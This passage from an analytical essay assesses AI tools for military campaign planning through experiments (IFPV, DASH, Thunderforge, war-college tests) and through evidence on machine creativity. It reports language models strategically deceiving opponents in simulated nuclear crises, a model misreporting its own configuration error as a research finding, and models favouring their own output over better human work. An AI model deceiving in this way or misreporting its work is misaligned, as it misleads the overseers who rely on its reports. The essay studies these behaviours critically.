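3. A "Planner" turns the routes and estimates into a timed sequence of actions for every aircraft.
4. A "Validator," which applies fixed rules, looks for violations such as firing more missiles than an aircraft carries. It sends any errors back to the Planner for repair.
5. A simulated opponent fights the finished plan repeatedly, and the software scores the results.

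The opponent is a small language model that Huang and colleagues trained on simulator records to predict where aircraft will go next. In training, they weighted mistakes about the bombers more heavily than mistakes about the fighters. The model positions its defenses against the path it expects the bombers to take. This opponent is a tougher test than a scripted enemy that does the same thing in every run.

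The score for a plan P is

score(P) = λ₁ × success − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation

Success is the share of runs in which the bombers destroy the target. The cost term combines aircraft lost and ammunition used, and deviation measures how far the aircraft strayed from their planned paths. Someone has to choose the weights for these three terms, and Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve that kind of judgment for people. Deviation is an odd measure of military quality, because it penalizes a plan when aircraft leave their routes even if the raid succeeds.

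The table gives results against the trained opponent, with IFPV's planning agents in the top row and ordinary language models below. Losses are the average number of aircraft lost.

| Source of the plan | Success, easy setting | Success, difficult setting | Average losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPV's planning agents | 62% | 60% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 51% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 53% | 1.36 |
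| GLM-5 | 27% | 0% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4% | 1% | 2.29 |

Huang and colleagues report that their system achieved a 19.4% gain in mission success and a 41.7% reduction in cost over a language model that writes the plan in a single step. Dividing the work among agents and checking the result evidently helps. But they compared the system only with other machines, so the study cannot show how an officer would have done. Two of the ordinary models did better in the difficult setting than in the easy one, which suggests that chance accounts for differences of several points. Google has since released a newer generation of Gemini, which may need less help from the surrounding system.

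Switching the opponent affected the results much more than most changes of planner did. In the easy setting, plans by Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 67% of the time when GLM-5 controlled the defenses and 4% of the time against the trained opponent. The 67% may rest on very few runs, because all the averages reported against GLM-5 are exact multiples of one third. Even so, a simulated success rate means little unless the reader knows how good the simulated enemy is.

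IFPV can find an unexpected route or a clever sequence of diversions, but it builds every plan from a limited set of actions, such as moving, firing, suppressing and escorting, on a two-dimensional map. The attackers must also follow the plan to the end without changing it. Huang and colleagues chose this rule to test the plan itself rather than later improvisation, but it leaves out the branches and sequels that take up so much of a real staff's time.

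### DASH-2: ten options in eight seconds

The Air Force calls its experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH-2, six companies and one in-house team had two weeks to build tools for "matching effectors," or choosing the best available weapon system for a given target. This is similar to the drone and helicopter assignment problem. The developers watched battle management crews work without AI, then designed software to help them. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

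In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that staff using traditional methods had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." The errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for a cloudy day, when clouds can hide the target from the sensor.

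The official account is more favorable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance." In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The two versions are compatible, because crews make unworkable plans too. Suppose that 70% of options were valid whether crews or software produced them. Three options from a crew would then include about two good ones and one bad one, while ten from the software would include seven good and three bad. The error rate would be the same, but the commander would get about three times as many bad plans from the software. Henley describes the error rate, while the general was worried about the bad plans that somebody still has to find. The published accounts do not give the crews'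 validity rate in DASH-2, so the 70% figure for them is only illustrative.

The general blamed the errors on the short schedule and expected later tools to make fewer. A missing weather check is easy to add once someone notices the omission, but in a war a commander may learn of it only when a strike fails.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

Later that fall, DASH-3 set harder problems. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft whose base was damaged, protect a disabled Navy ship and investigate a strange electromagnetic signal. The Air Force judged each course of action for tactical validity and for viability, which roughly means whether a force could carry it out with the fuel, time and aircraft available.

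Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced its plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. This is stronger evidence than DASH-2 because the best machine beat people on quality as well as speed. It also answers the objection that people make fewer plans because they make better ones.

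The comparison still favors the machines, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The Air Force has given neither the average tool's score nor the best crew's. Picking the top scorer after the test also inflates its score through luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, the top tool would usually score about 90%. Luck of this size cannot explain the 49-point gap, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to do somewhat worse next time.

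The people were also at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, as saying that the organizers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and kept them under stress. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training, so the 48% does not measure how well experienced campaign planners perform. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the data and networks that operators normally use.

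People and machines received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance. Many people forgot or confused the details once the clock started, while the software retained them all. This is a military advantage, because officers in a war also have to absorb new facts when they are tired. But staff at the company behind the 97% had standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use beforehand. Crews presumably spent some of their 19 minutes per plan on similar work, but the machine's one minute does not include this preparation. The Air Force could have timed the preparation as well.

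The 97% score also covered only whether a plan could be carried out, so a viable plan could still need improvement. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a skeptic, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced delays and closed airfields by hand.

Breaking Defense also reports that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps the Air Force team uses to produce an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7%. The Air Force could automate other steps too, but DASH-3 did not test them together.

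All of these problems were tactical. At Maren, the tools might work out which aircraft should strike the bridges, with what escorts and when. The commander has the harder task of deciding whether to strike them at all, because a viable plan to destroy them could still ruin the campaign.

### Why checking limits the gain in speed

At the rates the general gave for DASH-2, people produce 3 ÷ 16, or about 0.19, options a minute. The tools produce ten in eight seconds, or 75 a minute, which is 400 times as fast. But the general also wanted a person to confirm that each plan would work before anyone used it. If checking one option takes c minutes, a crew needs 5.33 + c minutes for each checked option and the software needs 0.013 + c. The machine's advantage is therefore

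(5.33 + c) ÷ (0.013 + c)

| Time to check one option | Crew's time per checked option | Time with AI per checked option | Advantage of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 400 times |
| 30 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 31 seconds | 11 times |
| 2 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 10 minutes | 15.3 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 30 minutes | 35.3 minutes | 30.0 minutes | 1.2 times |

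Two minutes of checking reduces a 400-fold speed advantage to less than fourfold. Making the software ten times faster would then save almost no time, because a person spends nearly all the remaining time checking. Adding a second checker would speed up both methods.

Two minutes may be too little time to check a plan for anything larger than a single strike. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in the July 2025 war game at the Army War College, the team's machine-made plan looked sound at first, and the players needed thirty minutes of play to discover that it ignored limits on resources. People who have written a plan themselves already know its weak points, so they may need less time to check it than the table assumes, which would further reduce the machine's advantage.

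More output also lengthens the backlog of approvals that Hill and Gerras describe. Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent two minutes checking each solution would need more than 200 hours to get through one company's output.

Software could narrow the 6,000 plans to five for an officer to examine by discarding those that break a rule, much as IFPV's Validator does, and ranking the rest. This is a sensible way to catch errors that someone has written a rule against, but it would have missed the infrared weapons unless someone had already added a rule about clouds. Software would also reject the other 5,995 plans without an officer seeing them.

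### Calculation, geography and memory

The Army War College came closer to the operational level in May 2025, when it tried Scale AI's Donovan in a weeklong classified war game. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan was weak in essential parts of planning. When players asked for a movement time, it generated a guess from its stored text instead of calculating the answer. It could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It also lost track of earlier rounds of work unless people managed its memory.

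A supply column at Maren shows how a plausible guess can be wrong. Its 200 trucks, spaced 50 meters apart, form a column 10 kilometers long. If they drive 120 kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour, the first truck arrives after four hours and the last arrives 20 minutes later. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of convoys may write "about four hours" without calculating when the last truck arrives.

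An army can leave such calculations to ordinary software, as Barry and Wilcox recommend. The War College's finding therefore reflects how the company built Donovan more than what AI can do. Wilcox and Pfaff explain that the fault persisted because the program that paid for Donovan licenses did not let the government fund improvements. Current models are far more capable than the one Donovan used in 2025, but the problem has not disappeared in practice, since the brigade at Fort Polk also received wrong movement times.

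Newer models did well in a different test at the same college. Early in 2026, faculty gave four commercial systems the oral examination that senior officers take after their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that all four passed. Anthropic's Claude earned an average equivalent to an A, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok averaged a B+. The college had given the models none of its course materials. Six of the eight examiners rated the systems' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students.

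The examiners asked unscripted follow-up questions, so the models could not rely entirely on prepared answers. The models made mistakes that matter to planners. Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the joint one, and ChatGPT described an outdated procurement system as current. Gemini's and Grok's answers got worse within about 20 minutes. The voice mode the college used may have caused this decline, but a model supporting a campaign staff would need to stay reliable over weeks of work.

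The examiners knew that they were questioning machines, so Boyce and colleagues want future rounds to use anonymous transcripts. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models showed strategic knowledge at the level the examination measures but not the judgment that military work requires. The examination could not have shown much about judgment either way, because discussing operational art for an hour does not show whether someone can design a campaign. The college gives the same examination to people without concluding that they lack judgment.

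### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

Thunderforge is the American project closest to operational planning as the term is used in this dispute. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organization that buys commercial technology, had given Scale AI a prototype contract for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Both are theater headquarters, well above the level of the crews in the DASH experiments. Thunderforge includes Anduril's Lattice software and a Microsoft language model.

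Besides drafting, Thunderforge's agents criticize a war plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and point out weaknesses that human planners have missed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Its designers intend the system eventually to search internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations. The Indo-Pacific command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The command planned this trial for an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

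The best-known result is a 36% time saving. Scale AI's promotional page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by that amount. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense item about the same Scale AI eBook, reports more narrowly that a "leading defense research organization" found teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups.

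A control group makes this better evidence than a demonstration, but mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it takes eight hours of a 24-hour planning cycle, cutting it by 36% saves just under three hours, or 12% of the total. Mission analysis also comes before anyone proposes a course of action, so the figure supports only a claim about preparing to plan. The only source for the figure is a company that sells the product. *Media Monitor* does not name the research organization or explain how it judged quality, and nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Thunderforge's plans yet.

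Scale AI says in another document that military pilot programs yield "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchases. Military schools have begun to collect some. In one experiment described in Small Wars Journal, 14 students performed mission analysis by the usual methods while two others built AI agents to do it. According to War on the Rocks, the Marine Command and Staff College gave a few students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–2025, mainly to learn how to teach with it. Neither trial was designed to test whether plans made with AI would win more often than plans made without it.

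### The Chinese battalion agent

China's most widely reported system is more limited than the headlines about it. CW Pakistan attributes it to a team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defence Technology, whose paper appeared in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation* in March 2026. The team suggests that the system may be the first autonomous command tool in frontline use. It combines language models with live battlefield data, filters out unimportant reports and shows commanders where the tactical gaps are. These functions inform a commander's decisions, so the system is decision support even though it is described as autonomous.

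The team tested it in simulated amphibious assaults. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, reports that the AI made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders and identified relevant information with more than 90% accuracy. A landing is a good test of filtering, since reports arrive from ships, aircraft and beaches at once. But neither figure measures the quality of a plan, since a commander could have the right information and decide quickly but still attack the wrong beach.

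Even the 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how the team counted. If the system misses one relevant report in ten, at Maren it might discard the footage of the fuel trucks, which was the only clue that the silent division was withdrawing. A filter trained on earlier battles is most likely to drop a report unlike any it was trained on. The system works at the level of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. It is separate from the Chinese "virtual commander" for large joint war games, which Chen reports researchers keep confined to a laboratory.

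### Originality and victory remain unmeasured

The Air Force counted plans and checked whether they could work, but it published no measure of whether any of them was original. Counting doesn't establish originality, since 300 answers to one problem may be small variations on a single idea. Checking viability can even rule out original plans; judges might have failed Grant's Vicksburg plan if they had rated it beforehand. A fair test would ask experienced judges to rate how different the plans are from one another and from what other staffs propose, and then play out the strange ones instead of rejecting them on paper. Researchers have studied machine creativity in other fields, but the published planning experiments did not measure it.

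None of these studies has measured success against a thinking enemy over a campaign. IFPV's opponent reacts, but only within one raid and against attackers who cannot change their plan. The DASH crews solved separate problems within an hour. In a campaign, the enemy learns from one battle and prepares differently for the next, and a decision that looks excellent at first may leave the force without fuel weeks later.

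Such a test is possible but slow. Suppose officers and a machine commanded opposite sides in war games, and the machine was good enough to win 60% of them. Researchers would need about 200 games to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage at the usual level of statistical significance. If each game took a week, as the War College's did, a single group of players would need almost four years, and by then the AI model that played the first game would be long out of date.

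## Whether machines can be creative in the way war demands

AI systems have produced original work in Go, mathematics and machine-learning research. People in these fields can usually find out whether a new idea works before anyone's life depends on it, but commanders often can't. A machine that does original work in these fields may therefore still be of little use in designing a campaign.

### Three ways to reach a new idea

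A creative idea is both new and valuable. A program that picked actions at random for the Maren task force would soon write a plan that nobody had considered, but the plan might be useless, such as one that landed the field kitchens before the combat troops. A staff that copies a sound plan from a manual isn't being creative either, because the plan isn't new.

Novelty also depends on who is encountering the idea. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A commander mainly needs a plan that the enemy does not expect. In 1847 Winfield Scott, with the young Grant in his army, gave up his supply line to the coast and marched on Mexico City. Grant used the same idea at Vicksburg sixteen years later, and it still worked. A machine that only reuses ideas from its training text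 could therefore produce a plan that is creative enough for war.

Boden described three ways of reaching a new idea.

*Combining* means joining familiar ideas that people had kept apart. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British attacked with hundreds of tanks and with artillery that opened fire without the usual ranging shots, so the Germans had little warning. The British already had the tanks and the gunnery methods. Using them together let the British break into the Hindenburg Line on the first day.

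*Exploring* means searching a known set of possibilities for something others have missed. In September 1950, General Douglas MacArthur landed a force at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army. Amphibious landings were familiar, but many officers thought Inchon was a terrible place for one because its tides rise and fall by about thirty feet. The landing succeeded, and United Nations forces retook Seoul about two weeks later.

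*Changing the space* means dropping or altering a rule that had limited the possibilities. Allied planners knew that an invasion of France would need a port, and that the Germans had fortified the ports. Instead of capturing one at the start, the Allies towed two artificial harbors across the Channel to Normandy in June 1944. A storm soon wrecked one, but the other handled supplies for months.

The task force at Maren is in a similar position. It can supply only one division over open beaches, and its planners have concluded that it must take the port. A planner who asked how to get more harbor capacity, instead of how to take Maren, would find options that aren't on any list of attacks on the city, such as building a harbor. The staff can consider that option only if somebody thinks of it. It might still take too long, because the Allies spent months building their harbors and this campaign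 has to end before winter.

The distinction between exploring the space and changing it is loose. An engineer might describe an artificial harbor as a combination of breakwaters, sunken ships and floating roads. A language model trained on histories of Normandy might immediately suggest one from precedent, while officers were still comparing ways into the city.

### Which kinds a campaign requires

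Most campaign design consists of combining and exploring. Planners already know the forces, weapons and basic actions, and they look for an arrangement the enemy has not prepared for. Changing the space of possible plans matters when every option on the list depends on the same mistaken assumption.

The work at U.S. Forces Japan included such a case. Denzel explains that traditional planning tools, such as lines of operation and decisive points, work best when one logic governs the whole mission. When none of the models' frames fitted the command, the planners dropped the requirement for a single frame, which in Boden's terms changed the space the models had explored.

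Denzel warns that a staff may never notice when a machine has forced a problem to fit doctrine, because the result looks orderly. The case is still weak evidence that machines cannot take the last step, because Denzel does not report that anyone asked the models whether the command needed a single frame.

### From Go to open problems in mathematics

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, is the best-known example of machine creativity. From training on human games, the program estimated that a person would choose the move about one time in 10,000. It played the move anyway because its search, which drew on millions of games against itself, rated the move highly. AlphaGo had separate estimates of how unusual a move was and how good it was, which are roughly the two parts of the definition of creativity.

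Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely. The program misjudged the position, made several poor moves and lost the game, though it won the match. A machine can therefore be original and still respond badly to an opponent's originality, which would be a serious weakness in war.

Go shows only that a machine can explore, since players cannot change the game's rules. Mathematicians have much more freedom, because they can introduce new concepts and borrow methods from distant fields. AI's record there was modest until 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the fullest count of AI's recent results in mathematics, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Within six months, machines and people resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph,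 2026) quotes a passage of the analysis that covers the top 300. Of the 95 problems in that group resolved in 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88, and people alone resolved seven.

Most AI results in mathematics are something other than counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, even though a fast computer can check many cases. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of these results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

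Many of the results combine existing ideas. One of OpenAI's papers proves a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favorite tricks, which replaces a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics. It appeared in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" of two problems that Sauer considered as different as problems could be. The British joined distant ideas in a similar way at Cambrai.

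Other results come closer to changing the space. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the question stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula. OpenAI's proof avoids the need for that definition, much as the Allies avoided attacking a port.

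Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published another example in October 2026. Many results in computer science rested on two assumptions about how fast any algorithm could be. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted both assumptions, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The exponent in the running time fell only from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. These gains have no practical value, but researchers can no longer assume that the old limits hold.

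The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's 372 papers contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to absorb. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. In physics, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open theoretical problems, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These results make it hard to maintain that a system trained on existing text cannot produce anything both new and valuable.

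A narrower objection survives, which is that much of the creative work lies in finding the right concepts and questions, and a count of solved problems misses it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding," not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes one of his own theorems as surprisingly easy to prove once he had the preliminaries right. People had already stated every problem that djbinder counted. The staff at Maren also has a stated problem, but its best move may be to replace that problem with a different one.

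### Unfamiliar tasks and the choice of experiments

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what the problem is when no one has stated it. Players enter small puzzle worlds without instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every world, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

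Progress this large in eight months undermines any confident forecast that machines will keep failing in unfamiliar situations. But the test is easier than war, because its hidden rules stay the same while the player experiments and no opponent plants false clues.

Research is closer to campaign planning because both require deciding what to try next with limited resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight machine-learning problems. The model being tested designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Each run had 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions without AI advice, and the model was compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

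Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' best attempts, which needed about 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score. Because there were so few problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored the experts because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the model's runs but took only the best human attempt. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

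To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 machine-designed solutions by comparing them with published research. None contained a structural component missing from the literature. Neither did any of the human solutions, of which 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. The machines won by combining and exploring well, and the experts worked the same way. Forty hours on one chip may also leave little room for invention.

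Models showed weaker judgment in other tests. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and held them to the standard it would apply to an employee. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. In research work the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

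In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A planning system that made the same mistake might report to the staff at Maren that an assault always fails, when the simulation had run out of time before the assault ended.

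TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in most tests of that size, so the model barely beat chance. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

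Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE scores answers against experts' preferences, so a strange proposal that would have worked counts as a mistake if the experts disliked it. TasteVal scores by the outcome of the experiments. The model also sees a result after every experiment and can correct itself, whereas in TASTE it has to judge before anyone has tried anything. The commander at Maren has to judge the landing plan before trying it, which is closer to TASTE, where models did badly.

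### Simulated crises against an opponent

In war, unlike in mathematics or machine-learning research, an opponent may try to mislead the planner. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how language models behave against such an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one, and only that side knew about the replacement.

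Payne found that the models used deception effectively. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. At higher levels, its actions went further than its announcements 60% to 70% of the time. Its opponents never adapted, although they had the record of its past behavior. The models also gave plausible accounts of how their opponents thought.

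The design made deception easier to discover because the models had to make an announcement and take an action separately on every turn. The opportunity to deceive was therefore built into the game, though the models chose when and how to use it. Military planners also use established methods of deception, so the skill is useful even if the models did not invent it.

The models' forecasts failed when opponents changed their behavior. In one game, GPT-5.2 spent many turns doing less than it threatened. Gemini noted the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions, and predicted a large conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the game's accident rule turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini warned that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike, but then predicted another threat. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake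 before the Egyptian attack of 1973.

The games also tested a concept that matters at the operational level, Clausewitz's culminating point, after which an attacker who presses on loses the advantage. Payne reports that the models usually kept escalating when they should have considered consolidating their gains. At Maren, a commander with the same habit might send a worn-out division inland on the day the port fell.

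These results are a warning, but they do not show how the models compare with generals, because no people played. The states were also fictional, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways from those without. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which even older language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and were easily swayed by how the scenario described the situation.

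### How varied machine plans are

An army needs variety as well as originality. If one model advises every headquarters, they may all make the same unusual choice, and it will soon stop being unusual. Payne's games show how narrow a model's range can be. The models had 30 options, eight of which offered the opponent some concession, from a minor one to complete surrender. In about 650 choices, no model chose any of these eight, even when it was losing badly.

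Some good campaigns depend on giving something up. In 1812 the Russian commander Mikhail Kutuzov abandoned Moscow to Napoleon but kept his army intact, and the French had to retreat before winter. The finding from Payne's game suggests that a staff should ask explicitly for plans that yield ground. It does not prove that models would miss Kutuzov's option, because the concessions in the game are not the same as a planned withdrawal.

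The even weighting of objectives that Denzel noticed in machine-made plans is another kind of narrowness. Denzel thinks that competent drafts that take little effort to produce help planners see which of their plans differ only on the surface. A staff could test for this by comparing how the three courses of action for Maren weigh speed, casualties and the harbor. If all three weigh them in the same way, they may be the same plan.

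An enemy may be able to consult the same model. Suppose that, when asked how to take Maren, the model recommends cutting the bridges first in six answers out of ten, an immediate assault in three and something unusual in one. An enemy who asks often enough will learn these proportions and prepare for an attack on the bridges. A commander who accepts the model's first answer then has a 60% chance of choosing the plan the enemy expects.

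If each answer has a 10% chance of being unusual, asking ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one unusual answer, and asking thirty times gives a 96% chance. The lack of variety therefore depends partly on how the staff uses the machine. But the staff still has to decide whether an unusual plan is brilliant or foolish, and mathematicians can make that judgment much more easily about unusual ideas in their own field.

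### Why a proof is easier to check than a plan

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems, and it produced results on 372, or roughly 9%. This low rate is no obstacle in mathematics, because a reader can discard failed attempts. For 42% of the results, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Alpöge also released a 17-million-line Lean archive with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

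OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others after checking revealed errors. Leech and colleagues also note that a Lean proof establishes only the statement entered into it, so a person must still confirm that this statement matches the original problem. War games have a worse version of this limit. A war game can show that a plan beats the enemy in the software, but the real enemy may be different, and nobody can rule that out by reading nine lines of code.

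Denzel writes that judgments in campaign design "cannot be proven correct in advance." A staff can say only that a plan is plausible if certain assumptions hold. Most armies would therefore use simulation in place of proof. Park and colleagues propose a system that would run each course of action through an AI war game and select the one most likely to succeed. They acknowledge that wrongly predicting the enemy's plan can ruin the friendly plan that depends on it, and that they still have to find enough data and validate their models.

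The quality of this substitute matters more than one might expect. Suppose a machine writes 1,000 plans for Maren and 100 of them would work, a 10% success rate that is about the same as the model's in mathematics. Suppose also that a war game passes 80 of the good plans. The table shows how the results change as the war game gets worse at rejecting bad plans.

| Share of bad plans that pass | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Chance that a passing plan is good |
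|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

A machine whose plans are usually bad would still be very useful if a war game could perfectly separate the good plans from the bad. If the war game passes one in five of the bad plans, more than two-thirds of the plans it approves will fail. A second war game with the same error rates would raise the share of approved plans that are good from 31% (the last row) to 64%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first game's. If both games are built on the assumption that the enemy will defend the port, they will pass many of the same bad plans. The first game also rejects 20 good plans, which may include the most original ones.

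TasteVal offers some evidence of how machines perform when they can't see how they are scored. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0 had been slightly more efficient than the experts on those problems, but its efficiency ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts had worked with the scores visible. The models sensibly built their own tests. However, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. An army that bases its simulation on its own past exercises could make the same error.

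Officers, like machines, cannot prove that a campaign plan will work. They rely on experience, argument and war games, and their armies have lost many campaigns that looked sound on paper. The lack of proof does not by itself favor human planners, but it removes the main advantage machines have in mathematics, where a checker lets them discard many failed attempts with little effort. An army that wants officers to make the final choice because it believes they choose better would need evidence that experienced officers reject bad plans more reliably than a war game does.

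### Deception, forecasts and tests in the field

An enemy can also corrupt the evidence a staff uses to judge its plans. After the drone filmed the fuel trucks leaving, the staff at Maren estimated a 19% chance that the silent division would relieve the port. That figure depended on one other estimate, a 5% chance of seeing the trucks leave if the division still meant to come.

If the enemy knows about the drone and would stage a false withdrawal 40% of the time before a relief attempt, the three products in the calculation become 0.28, 0.12 and 0.03. Relief is still the most likely explanation, at 65%, and withdrawal drops to 28%. The footage is the same in both cases. More footage would not help much if the enemy controls what the drone sees, and past battles may be a poor guide to how often this enemy stages such scenes. This problem does not arise in mathematics, where no opponent changes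 the numbers to deceive the person studying them.

Forecasting provides a partial check. A headquarters cannot score a plan before carrying it out, but it can score the predictions on which the plan depends. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If a machine predicts convoy arrivals, enemy movements and the garrison's behavior for two weeks, the staff will learn how far to trust it.

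Machines already forecast reasonably well where data are plentiful. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier scores. The simplest baseline is to predict that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that baseline's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap around 2030.

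A forecaster can score well on average and still miss the event that matters. Someone who gives a 90% chance of restraint on each of 19 turns against an opponent like GPT-5.2, and is right on the first 18, gets an excellent Brier score of 0.05 even if the last turn brings nuclear war. Forecasts about the options a commander rejects also can't be checked. If the task force leaves the bridges standing, nobody will find out what would have happened if it had destroyed them.

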